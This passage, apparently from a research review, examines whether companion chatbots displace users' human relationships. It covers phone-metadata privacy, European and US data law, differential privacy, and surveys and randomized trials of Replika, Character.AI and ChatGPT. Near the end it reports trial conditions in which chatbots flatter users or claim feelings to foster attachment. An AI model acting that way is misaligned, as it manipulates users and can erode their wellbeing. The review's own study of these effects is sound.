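Call logs can reveal sensitive information even though they don't include what anyone said. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) tested this in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, using the logs of 823 volunteers, which covered 251,788 calls. The researchers inferred that one participant who had phoned a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a heart monitor hotline probably had an irregular heartbeat, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*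 (2016). They inferred that another owned a semiautomatic rifle from calls to a gun dealer and a manufacturer's support line.

These examples came from a small selection of participants, so they don't show how often such guesses are correct. But people who use a chatbot for support may be more likely than most to have called a crisis line or an addiction clinic, and those calls are just as easy to interpret.

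Deleting names but keeping phone numbers does little to protect privacy. In Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), the researchers picked 100 numbers at random from their data and linked 60 of them to a person or business in under an hour of Google searches. Using online directories, Facebook and a cheap people-search service as well, they raised the total to 91. Some of those names may have been wrong or out of date.

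Researchers can replace each phone number with a random code, but a person's pattern of calls may still identify them. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, used 35 weeks of coded records from 43,606 phone customers. They trained a neural network to turn a week of a person's calls and texts into a profile. They then took a week of records from a known person and used the network to search for that person in data from earlier weeks.

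A method for matching people across two sets of phone records picked the right customer 15% of the time when it used only the person's own calls and texts. When it also used their contacts' calls and texts, it was right 52% of the time, falling to 24% when the two sets of records were 20 weeks apart. In Bluetooth data from more than 500 people, the method identified the right person 26% of the time from direct contacts alone.

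A trial whose participants don't know each other would have data only on their direct contacts, so the 15% figure is the more relevant one. It is probably too low for a small trial, because it comes from matching against 43,606 people. The right person was among the network's top 100 matches 62% of the time. Recruiting users' friends, which Bluetooth studies often require, would add the second layer of contacts that made identification much easier.

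An attacker would need another week of the same person's records, so the most likely attackers are a phone company, a messaging service or a controlling partner with access to her phone. The attacker would then learn whom she called in other weeks, and possibly her loneliness score if it was stored in the same file.

### What European law requires

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects Mia as well as the user. It gives researchers some flexibility, such as a presumption that they can reuse data collected for another purpose, provided they have a legal basis and adequate safeguards.

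The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, issued draft guidance on who qualifies. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) list six signs of genuine research:

- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge
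- the potential to contribute something new

A company's work can count as research. The draft gives the example of a start-up that studies bias in AI with a university, submits the project to an ethics board and publishes the results. In another of its examples, a retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing doesn't qualify. A chatbot company that searches its logs for signs that users call their friends, and publishes only flattering results, looks more like the retailer. A university running the same study would usually meet the test more easily because ethics review and publication are routine there.

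Both need a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and stronger grounds for sensitive data such as health information. The EDPB says researchers can ask for explicit consent if no specific law allows them to use health data. The user can consent to the use of her own depression score, but not of what Mia wrote about her own antidepressants. This is a strong reason to delete message text before it leaves the phone.

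Researchers normally also have to inform people whose data they got from someone else. There are exceptions, for example when finding those people would take disproportionate effort or telling them would seriously impair the research. The draft says researchers shouldn't rely on these exceptions routinely, and that they should still publish information about the study, such as on a website.

This rule is awkward for a chatbot trial. A university that held 50,000 phone numbers from participants' contacts could text them all, so it would struggle to argue that informing them took too much effort. But the texts would reveal who was using the chatbot, and some might cause arguments with the people the trial was meant to help participants see more of. If the numbers stayed on participants' phones, the university would have no numbers to protect and no way to contact anyone.

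A university can't avoid these duties by leaving the data with the company. In a similar example in the draft, a university decides what to study, and a loyalty-card company processes the data on its behalf. The university is still legally responsible, even though it never holds the data.

The rules may change soon. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that would clarify when coded data count as personal. The position also defines scientific research and gives it some exemptions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet begun when Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* appeared on 27 November.

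### What American law requires

The US has no equivalent national law covering all personal data. Coverage under HIPAA, its best-known health-privacy law, depends mainly on who holds the data. HIPAA's security rule applies to health plans, clearinghouses, healthcare providers and companies that handle electronic health data for them. Experts told CyberScoop that HIPAA almost certainly doesn't cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. HIPAA could therefore protect a conversation about panic attacks in a hospital's app but not the same conversation in a general chatbot.

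The Health Breach Notification Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission updated in 2024, requires some companies outside HIPAA to notify people after a breach of their health records. A company's own unauthorized sharing of those records can count as a breach. In *Ring the Alarm*, Tatum (2026) welcomes the updated definitions but criticizes the agency's inconsistent enforcement. It is unclear whether the rule would cover an app sold as a friend instead of a health product.

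A university isn't automatically covered by HIPAA either, unless the study involves its hospital or clinic. Its main duties usually come from the federal rules on human research, which require ethics review and, in most cases, informed consent. Mia could count as a research subject herself if the researchers obtain identifiable private information about her. An ethics board can waive the need for her consent if the risk to her is minimal and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. A company that pays for its own study often doesn't have to follow these rules, although it can choose to.

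State laws add further limits. California, for instance, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, which makes audio sampling much harder there.

### Who refuses, and what that does to the result

Asking for private data can also weaken a study, because people can refuse to share it. Sharing rates vary widely, from 12% for phone screenshots in the study that Wu-Ouyang and Chan cite to 74% for ChatGPT data among follow-up respondents in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The follow-up respondents had been paid and had stayed to the end, so they were unusually cooperative. Neither study asked people to list whom they knew, a request that more of them might refuse.

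It isn't obvious whether lonely people would refuse to share their call logs more often than other people. Some might be ashamed of an empty log, while others might feel they had little to hide. Someone in an abusive relationship would have good reason to refuse whether or not she was lonely.

If lonely people do refuse more often to share their records, a trial could badly underestimate how much a chatbot helps. Suppose half of 1,000 users are lonely, and the chatbot gives each lonely user two extra conversations a week but doesn't affect the others. The true average gain is one conversation a week. If 20% of the lonely users and 60% of the others share their records, the researchers get data from 100 lonely users and 300 others, whose average gain is only half a conversation a week.

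If lonely people refuse to share their data more often than others, researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to the lonely people who do share, as long as everyone filled in a loneliness questionnaire at the start. This works only if the lonely people who share respond to the chatbot in much the same way as those who refuse. Researchers may not be able to check that in a trial of distressed users.

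Refusals to share records can also make the two groups differ. After a month of friendly conversations, chatbot users may trust the researchers more than the control group does, or they may have told the chatbot things they want to keep private. Researchers should therefore ask for permission to collect records before they assign people to groups. Some people will still withdraw later, but the chatbot can't affect who agrees at the start.

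### Collecting less

Most trials don't need a record that the user called Mia at 9:14 pm on Tuesday. The user could mark which of her contacts are friends or family in an app. The app could then count her calls and the people she spoke to, and send only the weekly totals. *openPDS*, an earlier proposal for protecting phone data, took a similar approach, using software to answer questions about a person's data without sharing the raw records.

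With only weekly totals, researchers can't check whether the app counted a voicemail as a conversation or tell whether a particular relationship grew. To let them track individual relationships, the app could give each contact a code that stays the same throughout the trial, so researchers can follow "contact 3" without knowing it is Mia.

The usual way to make such a code is to hash the phone number, which means running it through a formula that is hard to reverse. Hashing alone is weak protection because there are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer can hash them all in minutes to find the match. The app should add a secret key that never leaves the phone.

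Even good codes don't necessarily make the data anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, explain that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. A chatbot company that can match coded records to its own accounts would still hold personal data, while an independent university with no reasonable way to identify anyone might not. Under these guidelines, whether coded interaction data is personal would depend on who holds it and what other information they can get, whereas Creţu and colleagues concluded that their results make such data personal under the GDPR.

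Shorter collection periods also help. A week of calls at the start of a trial and another at the end would probably reveal fewer hidden illnesses than the roughly six months of records used in the Stanford study. But Creţu and colleagues' attack worked with profiles from a single week, so a short period wouldn't prevent identification.

To get more detailed data, researchers could recruit a smaller group of users whose closest contacts also consent. This approach would tend to exclude people who have nobody to ask, so it can't replace simple counts for everyone else.

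Finally, an independent body could hold the data. The EDPB describes a public agency that stores coded records about school pupils. Approved researchers analyse them remotely and can download only aggregated results. A similar body could receive call counts from users' phones and group assignments from the chatbot company. The company would never see who its users' friends were, so it couldn't use that information to keep users chatting longer.

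### How much noise can a trial afford?

Even a weekly total of calls can reveal private information. If Mia knows that her sister reported one call this week, and the two of them didn't speak, Mia can infer that her sister spoke with someone else. The app can hide this by adding a random number to each total before sending it. The random numbers average out to zero, so the group average stays about right.

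Differential privacy is a way of deciding how much noise to add. Its parameter, epsilon, limits how much anyone can learn about whatever the noise is meant to hide. With epsilon set to 1, seeing the noisy total can change the odds that a particular call took place by a factor of at most about 2.7. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could end up at most about 73% sure.

The most common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution. Its SD is:

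**noise SD = 1.41 × (the most that the hidden item can change the total) ÷ epsilon**

One call changes a person's weekly total by 1, so hiding it takes noise with an SD of 1.4, or a variance of 2. If weekly totals vary between people with an SD of 10, their variance is 100, and the noise raises it to 102. The required sample size is proportional to the variance, so the trial needs only 2% more people.

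But this hides only a single call. If the user calls Mia every day, removing Mia would change the weekly total by 7, and the privacy guarantee for Mia would be much weaker. The app could hide everything about one contact by counting at most seven calls a week with each person and adding enough noise to cover all seven. It could hide the user's whole week by capping the total at 50 and adding enough noise to cover the full range.

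| What the noise hides | Most it can change the total | Noise SD | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 1.4 | 1.02 times as large |
| All calls with one person | 7 | 9.9 | About twice as large |
| The user's whole week | 50 | 71 | About 51 times as large |

The middle option suits the problem of protecting people like Mia, and doubling the sample is expensive but possible. Counting how many different people the user spoke to would need less noise. Mia can change that count by only 1, however often she calls, so noise with an SD of 1.4 is enough to hide her. Either way, each further report weakens the protection. After four weekly reports, the limit on how far the odds can shift rises from a factor of 2.7 to about 55.

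Almost no trial could recruit a sample 51 times as large, which would mean 20,400 people per group instead of 400. An independent body could avoid most of this increase by collecting the true totals and adding noise once, to each group's average. One person's capped total can change the average of 400 people by at most 0.125 calls, so hiding it takes very little noise. About 445 people per group would then give the same precision as 400 without noise. Users would have to trust that body with their real totals, but anyone reading the published averages would learn almost nothing about any one user's week.

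## What have surveys and long-term follow-ups of users found?

Most research on chatbot users relies on self-reports, which avoids the privacy problems of call logs. Some researchers ask users directly how the chatbot affected their relationships. Others measure chatbot use and social life separately and look for a correlation, and a few have followed the same people for a year.

### Asking users what the chatbot did

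Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month. The students answered in late 2021, before ChatGPT, so the results are about an older kind of chatbot. In response to an open question about how Replika had affected their relationships with people, 23% of 976 students described it as stimulating those relationships, 8% as displacing them, and 69% reported neither. Of the other 30, who had volunteered that Replika stopped them from attempting suicide, 37% reported stimulation and 13% displacement.

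Roughly three times as many students reported a gain as a loss. But the students' own explanations are weak evidence that Replika caused the change, because they can't know what their social lives would have been like without it.

Gains are easier to notice than losses. A user may well remember the evening when Replika talked her into texting a friend, but if she didn't call someone because she was busy chatting, there is no call to remember.

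The survey also left out students who had given up on Replika within the first month.

Users' accounts are most useful for suggesting how a chatbot might help. One participant said Replika's advice helped them cope better with stress in a relationship. Researchers could follow this up by asking couples how well they get along.

### A snapshot of Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented personas, including fictional characters and romantic partners. They didn't rely on users to explain the effect. Their paper, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

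The researchers measured network size by asking how many relatives and friends people could confide in, using two questions adapted from the Lubben scale. Companionship was the main reason for using chatbots for 11.8% of users, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one.

People with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to choose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation in network size. The link wasn't statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions or from the chats that 237 of them donated.

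Wellbeing was the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, three of them about loneliness, support and belonging. People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower than other users, after adjusting for how intensively they used chatbots and for traits such as age and gender. The paper calls this a standardized coefficient, but the model's other figures suggest it is in points on the 7-point scale. That would make the difference about 0.36 standard deviations.

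The size of this gap depends on which factors the model adjusts for. People who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing, so adjusting for intensity probably makes companionship users look worse. In a model that adjusted for network size but not intensity, the gap was 0.22 points and only just statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use looked better among people with few confidants, as it should if chatbots made up for a lack of friends. But only about 133 people had chosen companionship, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

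The researchers did find that confidants mattered less for wellbeing among heavy users, and suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human ties. The same result also means that heavier use was linked to a larger gain in wellbeing among people with fewer confidants. In the model, one extra standard deviation (SD) in intensity of use went with 0.36 more points of wellbeing for someone whose network was one SD below average, and 0.14 more for someone one SD above.

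The researchers acknowledge that the survey can't establish causation. Chatbot companionship may make people unhappy, unhappy people may turn to chatbots for companionship (reverse causation), or something else, such as a breakup, may cause both. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) favours the first explanation, but a single survey can't support it over the others. The link between heavy use and loneliness within the trial by Fang and colleagues has the same problem.

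### Which came first?

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps identify causes, because a cause has to come before its effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults for 12 months, surveying them every four months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia completed at least one survey, and 979 completed all four. In each survey, about 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

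Suppose two of the surveys took place in January and May. A simple analysis fits two equations:

**isolation in May = a × isolation in January + b × chatbot use in January + other factors**

**chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × isolation in January + other factors**

The number b is above zero if people who used chatbots more in January were more isolated by May than others who had felt equally isolated in January. The number d is above zero if isolated people went on to use chatbots more than others who had started with the same level of use. Both can be above zero, in which case isolation and chatbot use would each increase the other.

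Folk and Dunn tested both directions with two outcomes: a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt from others, and a broader measure of social connection.

| | Emotional isolation | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling lonelier or less connected predict more chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict feeling lonelier or less connected later? | Yes | No significant link |

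The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, so a modest change in technology use is less likely to shift it. That is plausible, but the effect on isolation could also be a false positive, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

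Noisy answers can produce a false effect in this kind of analysis. Suppose people's real loneliness never changes and chatbots don't affect it, but lonelier people use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.30. If the answers about loneliness have a reliability of 0.50, b will still be about 0.11 SD. This happens because January's answers measure loneliness imperfectly, and chatbot use is correlated with the part they miss.

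With three or more surveys, researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each person with their own usual levels of chatbot use and loneliness. If a shy user is always lonelier than average and always chats more, that pattern no longer counts as evidence that one causes the other. Folk and Dunn had enough surveys to do this, and they describe their results in terms of increases in people's use and loneliness.

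Changes during the year could still explain the link. Major events such as moving house or a breakup are an unlikely explanation, because the surveys asked about them and Hedrih reports that they weren't followed by more chatbot use. But a user who is slowly drifting away from her friends might have no event to report, and the drift could make her use the chatbot more now and feel more isolated four months later.

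The isolation question is about feeling cut off from other people, so a chatbot's company is less likely to improve answers to it than answers to some items on the UCLA scale. But the question doesn't measure contact, and users might feel more isolated only because their friends now seem less attentive than the chatbot.

### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions*, by much the same team as the Character.AI snapshot, did measure in-person contact. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. In the second survey, participants reported how much time per day they had spent with other people in person over the past week, on a six-point scale from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours.

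People who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up reported less time with others. The figures show the difference in in-person time, in SD, that went with one extra SD of each kind of engagement:

| Engagement at follow-up | All 439 people | The 331 still using chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to confide in chatbots | −0.15 | −0.11 |

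The full group includes 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers set their engagement to zero. Excluding these people weakened the link slightly.

People who spent one SD more time with others had wellbeing about 0.14 to 0.15 SD higher, after adjusting for their wellbeing a year earlier. *Living with AI Companions* interprets this as displacement: chatbots take up time users would have spent with people, which lowers their wellbeing. Multiplying the estimates for these two steps gives the size of the proposed effect, which for intensity is 0.17 × 0.14, or about 0.02 SD. Even if the displacement explanation is right, the average user loses very little wellbeing this way.

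### Is it displacement?

The 12-month study is weaker evidence of displacement than its length might suggest, because the researchers asked about in-person time only at the follow-up. The link between chatbot engagement and in-person time therefore comes from answers to the same survey, so either could have affected the other.

The model for in-person time also didn't adjust for people's earlier wellbeing. Someone who was depressed at the start might have stayed home more and used chatbots more a year later, without either causing the other.

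Follow-ups are most useful for testing whether early use predicts later outcomes, and here the evidence was weak. *Living with AI Companions* found no significant direct link between intensity of use at the start and wellbeing a year later, once the model included later use and earlier wellbeing. It did find a small indirect link, of −0.03 SD, through people who started as heavy users and stayed that way. But the second half of that link, from later use to wellbeing, again relies on measures from the same survey. When the researchers replaced later use with estimates that gave more weight to use at the start, the association with wellbeing shrank towards zero. Reverse causation would produce this result, but so would chatbots doing harm only in the short term.

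The result for confiding also fits poorly with the simplest version of displacement, in which an hour with a chatbot is an hour less with friends. Willingness to confide had almost the same link to in-person time as intensity did, even though a user can tell a chatbot her secrets in ten minutes a day. Perhaps users who confide in a chatbot feel less need to see a friend. Or perhaps people who find it hard to open up to others both avoid company and prefer chatbots.

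In-person time is also an imperfect measure of offline ties. The question left out calls and messages but included time with classmates and coworkers, so a user who started working from home would report fewer hours even if their friendships hadn't changed.

Asking participants at the start about their in-person time would have helped, but the study would still have needed a comparison group because people are talking less anyway. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio samples from over 2,000 people, in which daily spoken words fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019.

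### Who came back?

The follow-up lost 63% of its participants, mostly because about 60% of the original sample had stopped using Prolific, the survey platform where the researchers had recruited them, and the researchers couldn't contact them. This is less worrying than if unhappy users had refused to take part, but people may leave a survey platform because they have found a job or have less free time, and either could affect their social lives.

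Heavier users and happier users were less likely to return to the study. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start, and about 27% lower for each extra standard deviation of wellbeing. Losing people who were both heavy users and happy would make heavy use look slightly worse among those who remained.

Dropout also makes the averages misleading. The average rating for a sense of belonging was 4.50 out of 7 in the first survey, which covered all 1,182 people, and 3.82 in the second, which covered only the 439 who returned. Those who returned had lower wellbeing to begin with.

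The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results for it. The best predictor of returning was how many earlier tasks a person had completed successfully on Prolific. The correction assumes that this number has no other connection to the outcome. That is doubtful for in-person time, since someone who does thousands of online surveys may well spend fewer hours with other people. Among those who returned, the people who most resembled the dropouts reported more in-person time, so the missing participants probably had different social lives, and the correction may not fully account for that.

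The two Character.AI studies also found different results for heavy use. In the one-time survey, heavier users had higher wellbeing. In the follow-up, after adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier, heavier current users had slightly lower wellbeing, by 0.08 SD. The two samples probably overlap, so a difference between platforms can't explain the reversal. It may reflect the adjustment, which users returned for the follow-up, or a real change over time. Because the direction of the result is inconsistent, it isn't a sound basis for claims about harm.

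### The internet paradox

Robert Kraut, an author of both Character.AI studies, had earlier worked on a similar question about the internet. In 1995 and 1996, he and colleagues studied new internet users in Pittsburgh, from 93 families according to Carnegie Mellon News (2001). In 1998, the team reported that using the internet seemed to reduce people's social involvement and wellbeing. They called this a paradox because people mostly used the internet to communicate, which usually does them good. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes the effects as small but reliable.

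Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2002), in *Internet Paradox Revisited*, followed 208 participants from the original study for three years and found that the harm it reported had faded. They also surveyed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or television. In that group, internet use generally went with more communication, more social involvement and better wellbeing. Extraverts and people with more social support benefited most, while introverts and people with less support did worse.

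This precedent is a reason not to assume the Character.AI results are permanent, even if they are correct. The early harm may have faded because people learned to use the internet in better ways, and chatbot users could do the same. It may also have faded because more of their friends and relatives went online. Wider adoption is unlikely to help chatbot users in the same way, because a companion app doesn't become a better way to reach friends and relatives when they install one too.

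Chatbots may also benefit different people than internet use did. Internet use seemed to help people who already had support, but in the cross-sectional Character.AI data, heavy use was associated with higher wellbeing mainly among people with few confidants. If these patterns are real, an average across all users would hide them.

The studies also recruited people at different stages of use. Kraut's participants were new to the internet, whereas everyone in the Character.AI follow-up had used the app for at least a month before the study began, and about half had used it for more than a year. A study of established users will miss the effect if a chatbot changes people's social lives mainly in the first few weeks, or if people who lose touch with friends soon notice and delete the app.

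## What have trials found when people are given a chatbot?

Trials decide at random who gets a chatbot, so they can separate the chatbot's effects from differences in who keeps using one, which surveys of existing users can't easily do. Five trials of two to four weeks have looked at users' social lives, and none gives good evidence that a chatbot increased people's contact with others. In one, people given a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people given a neutral one, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

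The trials compared chatbots with very different alternatives, including word games, a fellow student and other chatbots, so a finding of "no effect" may mean only that two chatbots did about equally well.

### Replika or Wordle

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) came closest to comparing a companion chatbot with no companion. It randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play New York Times word games such as Wordle. Both groups had to do their activity for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days and send in screenshots as proof. Those who finished averaged 6.6 days a week in both groups, so low use of the chatbot can't explain the results.

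Word games are a sensible comparison because they take the same ten minutes a day as Replika. If Replika users had seen less of their friends than people with no daily task, the lost time alone might have been the reason. But plenty of people send their Wordle scores to friends, which could make Replika look slightly worse by comparison.

The researchers measured "social health" by averaging 18 ratings. Some cover social ties, such as whether people have others to do enjoyable things with and how pleased they are with their friendships. Others cover spare time and creative expression, but none measures how often people have seen anyone.

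In a trial comparing three weeks of Replika with word games, social health and loneliness didn't differ significantly between the groups at any point. But only 155 people finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the word-game group. A simple comparison of groups that size would detect a true effect of 0.2 SD only about a quarter of the time. The effect would have to be about 0.45 SD to have an 80% chance of being detected. So three weeks of Replika is unlikely to greatly change the average participant's social life, but the trial could easily have missed a small gain or loss.

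Replika users did report a stronger "desire to socially connect" on days 7 and 14, averaging about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.5 for the other group. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, which would be encouraging, since wanting to see people comes before calling them. However, the three questions cover only whether a user wants to talk to someone, wants support or wants company "right now". She could be thinking of Replika when she answers, or she could want company because the chatbot has left her feeling lonelier.

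Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) said they had continued using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%) who had continued playing. Most of these Replika users evidently didn't form a lasting habit. They may also have benefited less than people who download a companion because they want one, a caveat that applies to every trial that pays people to chat.

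### A score that counts help and harm alike

Guingrich and Graziano also asked people how harmful or helpful their daily task had been for their social interactions, and for their relationships with family and friends. The answers run from 1 (very harmful) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very helpful). From these two answers the researchers calculated a "magnitude of social impact":

**magnitude = average distance of the two answers from 4**

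The distance is always positive, so "moderately helpful" (6) and "moderately harmful" (2) both count as 2. A second score, which they call directional, is just the average of the two answers. Four imaginary users show how the scores differ:

| What the user says about Replika | Social interactions | Family and friends | Magnitude | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helped with both | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
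| It harmed both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It helped one and harmed the other | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It made no difference | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The magnitude score is useful because it would be high if a chatbot helped half its users and harmed the other half, while the average directional score would be 4. But a high magnitude score can't show whether a chatbot is good or bad for people's relationships.

The paper's main positive finding uses this measure. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger social impact, with a correlation of 0.52, and the abstract says the pattern "may be cause for concern". But on the directional scores, these people said Replika had been more helpful to their relationships, with correlations of 0.61 on day 7, 0.67 on day 14 and 0.71 on day 21.

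Neither result is strong evidence that Replika changed anyone's relationships. The lottery didn't determine who would find Replika humanlike, and a user who likes the app may rate it highly on everything. People who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported a larger social impact from them (a correlation of 0.33), which suggests that some people give higher ratings whatever they are rating. Seeing Replika as humanlike wasn't significantly related to people's scores on the separate social health scale.

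The randomized comparison is more useful. The Replika and Wordle groups each rated their task's effect on their relationships, and the ratings didn't differ significantly.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

Li and colleagues compared texting a chatbot with texting a person among 296 students in their first semester at university, a time when many people are lonely but also meet many others. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with a bot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. The researchers had designed Sam to act like a caring friend who listened and checked in.

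Only the students who texted a peer were less lonely afterwards, according to the University of British Columbia's summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. It did leave students in a less negative mood than journaling, which fits with the short-lived relief that De Freitas and colleagues found.

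The trial had about 100 students per group, so it could have missed a small effect of Sam on loneliness. The abstract's conclusion that texting a peer "may be more effective" than texting a supportive chatbot is suitably cautious.

What students did after the two weeks is more relevant to ties than their loneliness scores. Students with a peer were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those with Sam and then the journal writers. If two strangers keep texting when they are no longer asked to, that is a direct sign of a new tie, and researchers don't have to infer it from a questionnaire about how supported the students feel. Students who kept chatting with Sam had not gained such a tie.

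It is less clear how many ties lasted, because UBC reports only how the groups ranked, without percentages. Two weeks of texting also falls far short of the roughly 50 hours that Hall estimated it takes to make a casual friend. A later check, perhaps at the end of the academic year, would show whether any of the pairs had become friends.

Li suggests that the peers helped because students could give something back. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. If she is right, making a chatbot even more caring won't fix the problem. The trial didn't test this explanation directly, and peers differ from Sam in other ways, such as being people the student might see in a lecture.

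The trial also doesn't show that Sam kept students away from other people. The researchers warn, according to UBC, that the results don't show chatbots to be harmful. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, adds that chatbot companions might be more valuable to people with fewer chances to socialize, such as some elderly adults. But for a university with lonely first-years, it's fairly clear that pairing students with each other is the better option, since it is inexpensive and worked better in this trial than giving them a chatbot.

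### One chatbot against another

The other three trials mainly compared versions of a chatbot. In the best known, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT in one of nine ways for four weeks. Its reported results have changed. The March 2025 abstract said that voice chatbots initially seemed better than text ones at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. It also said that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones.

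In October 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues revised their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They now report that the conditions assigned in their randomized experiment had no significant effects on loneliness, socializing with real people, dependence or problematic use. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that lonely people should speak to a chatbot rather than type is relying on a result that the researchers no longer report.

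Every participant had a chatbot, so this result shows only that the versions didn't differ detectably from each other. Small differences are still possible. With about 327 people using text and similar numbers using each of two voices, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth more precisely. They adjusted the internal calculations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday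 for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal topics or politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier chats.

People became more attached to the warmer versions. On 100-point scales, people with warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with colder versions, and felt about 10 points more understood. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions, and the researchers estimate that the typical AI model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm. But people in every group felt less understood as the four weeks went on, and this decline was faster with warmer versions.

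The trial had no group without AI. Instead, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later. They conclude that four weeks of use had "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". That term covers much more than contact with other people, so the finding is only indirect evidence about social ties. It counts against the idea that becoming attached to a chatbot makes people's lives better overall. But attachment isn't evidence that chatbots displace offline ties, since someone can be sad to say goodbye to a chatbot and still see her friends as often as before.

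### Heavy users chose to be heavy users

The revised abstract by Fang and colleagues still reports a link between heavier voluntary use and worse outcomes. Random assignment did not produce this result, though news coverage of a "randomized trial" can easily give the impression that it did.

The trial randomly assigned each participant a version of the chatbot, but participants chose whether to stop after the required five minutes a day or continue for another half hour. The heavy and light users within each group may therefore have differed from the start.

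Suppose that chatting has no effect on anyone's social life. In every group, half the people have a busy month, with 12 conversations with other people a week, and chat for only the required five minutes a day. The other half have a quiet month, with six conversations a week, and chat for 20 minutes a day because they have nothing else to do. Heavy users will have half as many conversations as light users in all nine groups, but the groups won't differ from each other. This is the pattern in the revised abstract, though it would also appear if heavy use did reduce contact.

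Adjusting for how lonely or sociable people were at the start helps with those who always socialize little, but not with someone whose partner goes abroad in the second week, because she seemed sociable when the trial began. Guingrich and Graziano also point out that the associations with heavier use were small.

Researchers could test the effects of heavy use by assigning it. They might ask half the participants to chat for five minutes a day and the other half for 30, then compare the groups as assigned. Some people in the second group would manage only ten minutes, but moving them to the "light" group would again mix the effects of use with existing differences between users, because the people who fall short may be the busiest.

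Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot was and found that moderate warmth produced the most attachment. Their comparison of daily use with a single conversation is somewhat weaker evidence, because it compares two trials that recruited different people from the same pool. It therefore depends on the two samples being alike.

### Less satisfied, with as much company as before

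A trial of flattering chatbots found a change in how people felt about their social lives but no clear change in how much time they spent with others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views, the neutral version took no side, and the challenging version questioned their reasoning. The fourth group had no AI.

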